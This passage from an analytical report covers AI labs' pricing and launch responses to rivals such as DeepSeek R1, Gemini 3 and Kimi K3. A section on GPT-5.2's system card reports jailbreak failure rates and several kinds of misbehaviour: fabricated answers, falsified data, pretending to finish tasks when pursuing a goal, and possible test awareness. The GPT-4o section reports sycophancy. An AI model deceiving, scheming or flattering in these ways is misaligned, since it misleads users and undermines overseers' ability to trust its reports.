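That was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are at home with their families. Baptista (2025), in *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, took the odd timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. The holiday launch is better evidence of this than the short gap after R1 alone, because a company free to choose its date would normally avoid a day when few customers are working. But Alibaba can't have trained the model in the nine days after R1, and its announcement compared Qwen2.5-Max with V3, which had been out since December. Most likely,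 Alibaba had a nearly finished model and brought the launch forward by days or weeks, though it had not previously announced a launch date that could confirm this.

Baidu changed its pricing and its open-source policy as well as its schedule. On 13 February, it said that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would be free from 1 April. It had been charging 59.90 yuan a month for the best version, according to Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024). The next day, Baidu announced that it would make the next generation of Ernie open source, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were the only viable path. The Standard's *China's Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open source* called this a major shift in strategy.

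R1 made it harder for Baidu to charge for its Ernie chatbot, but DeepSeek was probably not the only reason Baidu dropped the fee. CNN (2025) noted that Sam Altman had promised free access to GPT-5 just hours earlier, though ChatGPT wasn't available in China. ByteDance's Doubao had also overtaken Ernie in monthly iPhone users by May 2024, so Baidu had fewer subscribers to protect and more to gain from a free product.

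Baidu launched the free version in March, ahead of its own deadline, alongside a reasoning model, Ernie X1. X1's input price was $0.28 per million tokens, half of R1's, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu Launches Free Ernie Bot, New Reasoning Model to Rival GPT, DeepSeek-R1*. At the end of June, five weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Baidu published the weights of ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had now matched DeepSeek on openness as well as price. The Decoder described the Ernie 4.5 models' benchmark results as strong but not the best available.

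Other companies were just as busy. In late March, Rai and Sun counted at least ten major Chinese launches and updates in two weeks, nearly all of them open (*China floods the world with AI models after DeepSeek's success*). James Wilton, a pricing consultant, told them the companies might be willing to absorb the costs for now, but that the models wouldn't "stay free forever".

### Putting a rival's model in your own product

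Tencent responded to R1 by adding it to its own products. In February 2025, it began testing the full R1 alongside its Hunyuan model in Weixin's search function. It also let selected users of its Yuanbao chatbot choose between R1 and a Hunyuan reasoning model (Fortune, 2025). Yuanbao briefly became one of China's most popular downloads. Baidu also launched a search function that ran on DeepSeek's models, according to *Tencent, Baidu Look to Capitalize on DeepSeek's Stunning Rise* (Liu and Ding, 2025).

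Microsoft also offered R1 within days of its release, but as one option in Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue from which developers choose models to run on Microsoft's servers. Thurrott's *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek's R1 Available Via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* put the number of models on offer at more than 1,800. Adding R1 to such a large catalogue didn't amount to a judgement on OpenAI's models.

Tencent went further by offering its own users a competitor's model and inviting them to compare it with Hunyuan. It could do this because it makes its money from games, advertising and Weixin itself. A better chatbot helps keep people in Tencent's apps no matter who trained the model, whereas OpenAI would undermine its main product by offering R1 in ChatGPT.

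Adopting R1 also let Tencent keep its users while its own model was behind. By late March, Tencent had released its own competitor to R1, but Fortune (2025) still described the company as "playing catch-up" with Alibaba, which had pledged more than $50 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

### DeepSeek V4 and a permanent price that lasted 12 weeks

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 with open weights in two sizes, Pro and Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). Both could take in a million tokens at once. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that DeepSeek's own paper placed Pro three to six months behind the best closed models. Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The hypothetical firm from before, which uses 200 million input and 100 million output tokens a month, would have paid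 DeepSeek $696 a month and OpenAI $4,000.

DeepSeek then cut Pro's price by 75% in a promotion and made the discount permanent on 23 May, which lowered the same firm's bill to about $174. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had earlier blamed Pro's high price on a shortage of advanced computing power and had expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered more of its new AI chips. DeepSeek didn't disclose whether those chips were the reason for the cut.

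Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, responded on 27 May by cutting the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by as much as 99% to match DeepSeek's, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). MiMo-V2.5's usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, soon rose to 1.7 trillion tokens in a week, more than ten times the previous week's total, according to Jungco's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (2026).

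The older incumbents cut prices more selectively than in 2024. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) lists their offers. Alibaba took 50% off its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, but as part of a midyear sale. Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70%. ByteDance introduced a smaller version of its video generator at half the price of the standard one, but a video generator hardly competes with V4, a model for text and code. MiniMax, a smaller developer, halved the price of its new M3 models and also sold subscriptions.

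Tencent Cloud also hosted V4, and in June it cut its price for the model by up to 97.5%, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It had little choice, because customers could buy the same model directly from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek soon began raising prices instead. In mid-July, it started charging double during Beijing's working hours, and on 16 August it raised its prices again. The table gives V4-Pro's prices in yuan per million tokens. The last column shows the same firm's bill if none of its input is cached and it sends everything during the hours shown.

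| V4-Pro price | Cached input | Other input | Output | Month's bill, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price at launch | 0.1 | 12 | 24 | 4,800 |
| "Permanent" price, 23 May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Mid-July, peak hours | 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 2,400 |
| 16 August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 4,500 |
| 16 August, other hours | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 2,250 |

At peak hours, output now cost more than it had at launch. The price of cached input rose twelvefold, an increase of 1,100% (Caixin, *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)*, 2026). DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably". A lack of computing power had caused several outages that year, including one of about four hours on 22 July (Xu, *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, 2026). The company was also raising money and preparing to go public (Rai, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services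 by multiple times*, 2026), which gave it another reason to charge more.

The May price was probably not a loss-making one. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that month that the API business aimed to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost:

gross margin = 1 − (10 months / 60 months) = 83.3%

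DeepSeek's reported margin for January to July 2026 was 82.9% before research and salaries. This is an average across all its models and prices, so the margin on V4-Pro at its lowest price may have been thinner. At the average margin, a competitor charging the same prices could have running costs nearly six times DeepSeek's and still break even. Matching DeepSeek's prices was therefore less reckless than a 99% cut suggests, at least for a company with enough chips to serve the extra customers.

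DeepSeek's reversal also favoured Alibaba's approach, because when a challenger raises prices, a company can end a temporary sale without breaking a promise of permanent cuts.

### What is known about safety testing

The 2024 price war is weak evidence about safety testing, because companies don't need to retest a model to charge less for it. New releases are more relevant, but neither Baptista's report on Qwen2.5-Max nor DeepSeek's announcement of V4 mentions safety tests. The report covers the model's benchmark scores and the timing of its launch, and the announcement describes V4's abilities and efficiency. These omissions don't show that either company skipped or shortened its testing, because both texts are short and developers don't normally describe such tests in detail in a launch notice.

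Tencent called its use of R1 a beta test and began with selected users. That limited how many people would encounter any faults, but companies use beta tests to check quality and server load as well as safety.

Microsoft was more explicit about R1, saying that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" and that Microsoft's service filtered content by default. These checks protected Microsoft's customers but couldn't have delayed R1's release, because DeepSeek had already published the model.

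### Why Chinese companies matched more readily

The clearest difference from the United States is that customers in China could switch between models more easily. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Yicai in 2024 that Chinese models had become so similar that "if one internet company cuts prices, the others have to follow". Two years later, analysts at Bank of America still saw only small gaps between the leading Chinese models. Anthropic, by contrast, could keep its price after R1 because Claude was clearly better at programming.

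Customers also had more companies to switch to. Lim cites a count of over 200 large language models in China in 2024. China's technology companies were used to price wars too, having fought them over online shopping, cloud computing and electric cars. A manager who expects competitors to follow a price cut within hours has little to gain from waiting.

Owning a cloud business made the cuts affordable, but Google and Microsoft own clouds too, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Google's cheapest models already cost less than R1, and Microsoft could sell R1 alongside OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose from a price cut among American developers because they depended on selling their own models. China also had companies that depended on their own models, such as 01.AI, but they were small, and the four incumbents had other income.

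The contrast was smaller after R1 than one would expect from the 2024 percentages. OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model before Baidu dropped its fee, and both companies eventually published model weights. The contrast was greatest in May 2026, when Xiaomi cut its prices to DeepSeek's level while OpenAI was charging twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4.

Even in China, companies matched DeepSeek's price cuts only while they had spare computing power. When demand exceeds what a company's chips can handle, a lower price attracts customers it can't serve. By August 2026, Tencent Cloud had raised its API prices twice that year and Zhipu had raised its prices three times, despite the discounts in between.

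## OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3, December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, ten months after R1. DeepSeek's model had been about as good as OpenAI's and far cheaper, whereas Google's beat OpenAI's on many tests at roughly the same cost. OpenAI therefore had no large price gap to close. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the cost of running one suite of tests at $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $1,294 for GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI released the following month.

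Google could also reach users much more easily than OpenAI. It put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the first day. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) lists nine Google products with more than a billion users each. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford that Google might one day make Gemini entirely free, which could destroy OpenAI's subscription business.

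### What Altman sped up and what he put off

In late November, Altman warned his staff to expect "rough vibes". On 1 December, he sent a memo declaring a "code red", the term Google's management had used after ChatGPT launched. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted to improve the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation, among other things (Associated Press, 2025).

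The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks (reprinted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The code red also led OpenAI to postpone an expansion of its shopping features. The company had been counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030.

OpenAI gave a separate explanation for delaying ChatGPT's "adult mode," which it had promised for December and now expected in early 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*.

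In his memo, Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week. Goldman reported that Altman said the model, GPT-5.2, beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

### Whether GPT-5.2 came early

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| Mid-November | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 25 November | At least one outside tester has GPT-5.2 |
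| 1 December | Altman declares the code red and promises a new model the next week |
| 9 December | The launch date The Verge's sources expected |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 and its system card |
| 16 December | OpenAI releases a new image generator |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* reported that The Verge's sources called GPT-5.2 the company's first response to Gemini 3 and said it was ready. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had moved the launch up from later in December. TechRadar may have relied on The Verge for this, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

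Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date. She said OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months, and "we don't turn around these models in just a week". Executives added that business customers, including Zoom and the legal AI company Harvey, had been testing the model for "several weeks". Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must therefore have completed the model before the memo.

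The testers' dates support Simo on that point. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* notes that the reviewer Matt Shumer had access from 25 November, six days before the memo but about a week after Gemini 3 came out. If "several weeks" meant three, the business customers also started after Google's launch. OpenAI could have decided in November to release the model earlier because of Gemini 3, and Altman could then have announced the plan in his memo. In that case Simo would be right about the code red, although the executives also told reporters that it was wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

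GPT-5.2's speed and personality are further evidence that OpenAI designed it before the code red. Altman's memo had asked for a faster and more personal ChatGPT, but many of the users whose reactions Mowshowitz collected found GPT-5.2 slow and cold. OpenAI planned to address both problems with another model in January and then end the code red. The memo could therefore have changed only GPT-5.2's launch date and final preparations.

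OpenAI probably brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward. The evidence is better than for o3-mini, whose release window OpenAI had announced before R1 existed. OpenAI had published no date for GPT-5.2, insiders reportedly gave a later one, and Simo conceded that the extra resources had helped. But the time saved was small, because a launch planned for "later in December" could have come at most 20 days after the actual one.

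### What the staff wanted more time for

The Journal reported that some employees asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 and that executives overruled them. Its sources said the employees wanted more time "to make it better", which most naturally refers to the quality of the product. Better could include safer, but the Journal did not report that anyone had asked for more safety testing or considered the model dangerous. Readers could still easily infer that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short, and *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That's Everybody's Problem* (Schmitter, 2025) described the company as "prioritizing speed over safety".

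It also didn't say how many employees objected. Mowshowitz said the story would fit a reckless launch, but equally a team of 25 in which three people wanted more time. He saw no sign of recklessness in this release, but worried that OpenAI could hardly give every model proper safety attention if it made a habit of monthly releases.

The Journal reported a safety concern about how OpenAI trained its models. In the memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. OpenAI collects these choices on a huge scale and uses them to train its models to write the kind of answer people pick.

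OpenAI had relied heavily on this method for GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's main model in May 2024. Early versions trained this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning but did much better than expected on LM Arena, where users vote in a similar way. GPT-4o also began telling people what they wanted to hear. By the spring of 2025, some people who had talked to it for long periods had become delusional, and families later sued OpenAI. The company says how much the chatbot contributed is still unclear. Some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make a model unsafe.

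Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the problem and could now benefit from the method, which had greatly increased daily use. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Still, competition from Google gave OpenAI a reason to train future models to please people more, which could make them less safe even if the company tested them for just as long.

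GPT-5.2 shows little sign of this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, ranked it among the least sycophantic models available, although he was still testing it in very long conversations.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published the system card on launch day, which it had failed to do for deep research in February. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two main versions of the model: Instant, which answers straight away, and Thinking, which reasons first. The table shows how often each avoided giving an unsafe answer. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

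| Test | Instant 5.1 | Instant 5.2 | Thinking 5.1 | Thinking 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 93.8% | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 92.3% |
| Help with illicit acts | 85.3% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 95.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 97.6% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 97.5% |

Simo told reporters that OpenAI was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety". That was true of Thinking, which improved in ten of the 11 categories of harmful content and stayed level in the other. Instant improved in five, got worse in five and stayed level in one, though some of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

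Instant's largest setback was on jailbreaks, where its failure rate rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI attributed some of the increase to errors by its automated grader. The rest seemed to come from the model handling some requests for help with illicit acts worse than before, which the company said it would investigate "for future updates". This is the clearest case in which a later launch could have made GPT-5.2 safer, because OpenAI released the model with a problem it knew about. But GPT-5.2 Instant still resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the version of GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI had tested in October.

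OpenAI also checked GPT-5.2 Thinking for deception, meaning answers that misrepresented the model's own reasoning or actions. Automated monitors checked a large sample of conversations from a pre-launch trial on some ChatGPT traffic and found deception in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But when researchers asked about an image they had removed and demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single number, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI said the new model put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting that it couldn't see an image. When researchers relaxed the format, the rate fell to 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's 34.1%.

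OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.1, and kept the same safeguards. It judged the model below High in cybersecurity and in the ability to improve AI systems. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in six of nine scenarios, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an existing OpenAI programming model, succeeded in seven.

Two outside companies also tested GPT-5.2. Irregular, a security firm, measured its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Apollo found that GPT-5.2 sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task when its instructions gave it a goal to pursue. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, but said it might be more aware of being tested than some earlier models.

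The tests of GPT-5.2 were substantial and covered many kinds of harm, but OpenAI gave no dates for them and didn't disclose how long the outside companies had the model. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have tested for longer if Google had not released Gemini 3.

### A better model at a higher price

OpenAI raised its API prices with GPT‑5.2 to $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, up from $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5.1 (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Willison called this "a rare increase". The same hypothetical firm as before would pay $1,750 a month instead of $1,250.

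OpenAI said it charged more for GPT-5.2 because the model was more capable, and that in several tests it used so few tokens that work of a given quality cost less than before. At a 40% higher price, a customer breaks even if the new model needs about 29% fewer tokens for the same job. Customers who couldn't save that much could stay with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI still sold to developers and had no current plans to withdraw. ChatGPT subscription prices did not change.

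OpenAI raised its price by 40% with GPT-5.2, which a company trying to match a cheaper rival would not normally do. After R1, it had launched o3-mini at 93% less than o1. Google's advantage was in quality and reach, so OpenAI responded with a stronger model and a quick launch. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.2 Thinking as good as or better than human professionals 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models tied on the overall index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so by that measure OpenAI had caught up with Google but had not regained a clear lead.

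### OpenAI's earlier code reds

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before the one in December. He described a code red as a "focusing effort on one particular topic" in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had declared them in response to both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

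Altman confirmed the code red over DeepSeek in a podcast interview. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, quotes him as saying that it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly" and that he expected code reds once or twice a year "for a long time". He compared a new competitor to a pandemic, in which early action matters most. This helps explain why OpenAI reacted so strongly before it knew how many users it would lose. Okemwa, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than the company feared but, like DeepSeek, had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

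His admission makes it more likely that R1 changed OpenAI's priorities in early 2025, but it doesn't show which launches OpenAI moved. Altman said code reds usually lasted six to eight weeks. With one or two a year, OpenAI would be in a code red for 6 to 16 weeks a year, so about an eighth to a third of its releases would fall within one by chance.

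## American developers after Kimi K3 in 2026

On 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Shares fell at once. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released new models, cut prices or cancelled a planned price rise, and many commentators took these moves as responses to cheap Chinese competition. The episode was the closest repeat of the R1 shock, but K3 wasn't especially cheap, whereas R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, the same prices Anthropic was charging for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when R1 came out.

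### What K3 cost to use

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens at once. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That put K3 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, the next model down in Anthropic's range.

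Taboga compares each model's prices with the cost of running the whole index on it. The monthly bill is again for a firm that sends 200 million tokens and receives 100 million.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Month's bill | Cost of running the index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,100 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $4,000 | $3,443 | 69 |
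| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,500 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $7,000 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $1,000 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $720 | $712 | 177 |

If K3 and Sol used the same number of tokens, the firm would save 48% by choosing K3. On the index, the saving was only 29% because K3 produced about 130 million output tokens during the tests, while the median model produced about 63 million. At $15 per million, K3's output tokens account for about $1,950 of the $2,437 total.

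A simple formula separates the effect of price from the effect of length:

relative cost = relative price × relative number of tokens

K3's input and output prices were both 60% of Opus 4.8's, but running the index on K3 cost 65% as much, so K3 must have used about 8% more tokens. Its prices were 30% of Fable 5's, but running the index cost 43% as much, which implies 44% more tokens. These estimates ignore discounts for cached input. The Claude models and Sol also ran at their highest reasoning settings, so customers could narrow the cost gap further by choosing a lower setting, though the answers would probably be somewhat worse.

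The price per token is an even poorer guide to total cost when a model works as an agent. PitchBook (2026) points out that an agent repeatedly plans, uses a tool and reads the result, rereading a growing text each time, and that every failure adds more rounds. A model that costs half as much per token saves nothing if it needs twice as many attempts.

K3 may have compared better in programming, where customers repeatedly send much of the same text. *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports Moonshot's claim that its system could serve more than 90% of coding requests from its cache. But K3 was the slowest model in Taboga's comparison, at less than half the speed of Sol or Fable 5. Customers who mainly wanted to save money already had better options in Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu. Both were slightly weaker than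 K3 but completed the index for less than a third of its cost.

### Which shares fell

Taboga sets the market's reaction to K3 beside its reaction to R1.

| Change in price | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
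| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| Contracts on OpenAI's future shares | – | −5.0% |
| Contracts on Anthropic's future shares | – | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount as after R1, but different companies suffered most. R1's low training cost had made investors doubt that the industry would need so many chips. Moonshot made no comparable claim for K3. According to Taboga, investors learned that one more company could sell a model close to the best at the going rate, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and had little other business. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived, and MiniMax had the only open one that could process images and video directly. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they can make money from them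 through their other large businesses.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have deepened the falls or hidden part of them. The choice of dates is also partly a judgement. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, where light trading can distort prices.

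The periods also differ in length. Taboga measures from the first day's close to the last day's, so the January figures cover one day of trading and the July figures cover two. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so they have no January figures for comparison.

Comparing companies' share prices within July 2026 is more reliable than comparing 2026 with 2025, because a war or a general fall in chip shares can't easily explain why Zhipu lost 35% while Alibaba lost less than 1%. On that evidence, K3 was mainly bad news for other Chinese start-ups. American developers had less reason to panic than the headlines suggested, though Alphabet's and Meta's shares fell more than they had after R1.

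### The price changes of July and August

The three American companies made these changes in the five weeks after K3. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Change | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | $5, same as Opus 4.8 | $25, same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 to $0.20 | $6 to $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 to $2 | $15 to $12 |
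| 10 August | Anthropic cancels a rise for Claude Sonnet 5 | stays at $2, not $3 | stays at $10, not $15 |
| 13 August | Google releases Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75, half of 3.6 Flash's first price | $3.75, also half |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 to $4 | $30 to $20 |

Opus 5 was cheaper than Fable 5, but a firm already using Opus 4.8 would pay the same for each token as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* advertised it as close to Fable 5 "at half the price", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) counted it among the cheaper models that American companies were releasing to keep customers. Fable 5's customers would save money by switching if Opus 5 was good enough for their work. On one programming benchmark, its best score was within 0.5% of Fable 5's at half the cost per task.

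OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 prices on 30 July, three weeks after launching the model. Developers often wait months before lowering a new model's price, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). After R1, OpenAI had kept o1's price unchanged and offered a cheaper model instead.

Anthropic had sold Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model, at an introductory rate of $2 per million input tokens since 30 June and had planned to raise the price to $3 on 1 September. 吕 (2026) explains in *限时打折引流，Anthropic发布变相涨价版中端模型* that Sonnet 5 divides text into tokens differently, so the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Input that used to come to a million tokens could therefore have cost up to $4.05 after the planned rise, compared with at most $2.70 at the introductory rate.

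Google's new price was valid only until the end of 2026, and Google DeepMind also applied it to the three-week-old Gemini 3.6 Flash. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted that Google still hadn't released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model it had promised. Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the market, so it had more to offer customers who cared about cost and speed.

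OpenAI's price cut for Sol was also temporary. The announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), promised it for three months, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gave 21 November as the earliest end date.

### Whether K3 caused the cuts

On 11 June, five weeks before K3, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering significant price cuts because it expected Anthropic to lower its prices. Bloomberg's sources stressed that the talks were at an early stage. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to compete harder for customers. On 12 June, Semafor described the industry as already in its first price war.

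Chinese competition was already part of the pressure. Semafor put Fable 5's price per token at roughly 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4, and reported that some customers were using expensive models only for hard tasks and cheap open ones for the rest. In mid-June, the American government ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, and didn't lift the restrictions until the end of the month. 吕 writes that Chinese developers gained customers in the meantime.

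Taboga's figures from OpenRouter show that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of the tokens on the service in January 2026, but only 23% in the week beginning 20 July. Their share fell even though their volume nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion. K3 came out only four days before that week began, so it can't have caused much of the shift. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because the service makes it easy to switch models, but their choices show what other customers might do later.

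OpenAI gave efficiency as its reason. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs on its chips, which helped to cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains were separate and applied to the whole range, they would combine like this:

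new cost = 0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70 of the old cost

A 30% fall more than covers Terra's 20% cut, but not nearly all of Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI mentioned other improvements without giving figures, and it may have been earning a large margin on Luna. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, Altman had predicted so much usage that OpenAI would not need to be "a gigantically high-margin business" to pay for training.

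Luna's price is also the hardest to attribute to K3. At its original price, Luna would have cost the hypothetical firm $800 a month, compared with $2,100 for K3. Luna competed with other cheap models, several of them American. By mid-July, output from Grok 4.5 cost the same as Luna's, $6 per million tokens, and output from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $4.25. The day after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash that cost about 28 cents. OpenAI would have had good reason to make Luna cheaper even if Moonshot had never released K3.

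Sol was K3's direct rival, and its price cut looks much more like a response to K3. Before the cut, running the Intelligence Index cost $3,443 with Sol and $2,437 with K3. If four-fifths of Sol's bill was for output, as it was for K3, the new prices would bring Sol's cost down to about $2,390, just enough to remove K3's advantage. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

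OpenAI again cited efficiency in its forum announcement, and the hypothetical firm's 30% saving on Sol happens to match the gains OpenAI had reported in July. But OpenAI already had those gains on 30 July, when it left Sol's price unchanged. Greater efficiency made the cut affordable, but competition probably determined its timing. Opus 5 is as likely a cause as K3, since by then it led the index and had a lower output price than Sol.

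Anthropic's reasons are harder to judge. It announced the change to Sonnet 5's price in a short note at the foot of the launch page, gave no explanation, and didn't answer The Stack's request for comment. OpenAI had cut Terra to the same $2 input price 11 days earlier, so a rise to $3 would have made Sonnet 5 more expensive than its closest OpenAI equivalent. A price of $3 and $15 would also have matched K3's. Either comparison could have persuaded Anthropic to drop the rise.

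Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* attributes the model to developers' feedback and better algorithms. According to its model card, it was an improved version of 3.6 Flash, so Google could have produced it quickly. But better algorithms don't explain why Google also halved the price of the older model, which looks like a competitive decision.

K3 therefore probably strengthened an already strong case for lower prices. The American companies were competing with one another and with several Chinese developers, and no single challenger prompted all six changes.

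### How Anthropic had Opus 5 ready in eight days

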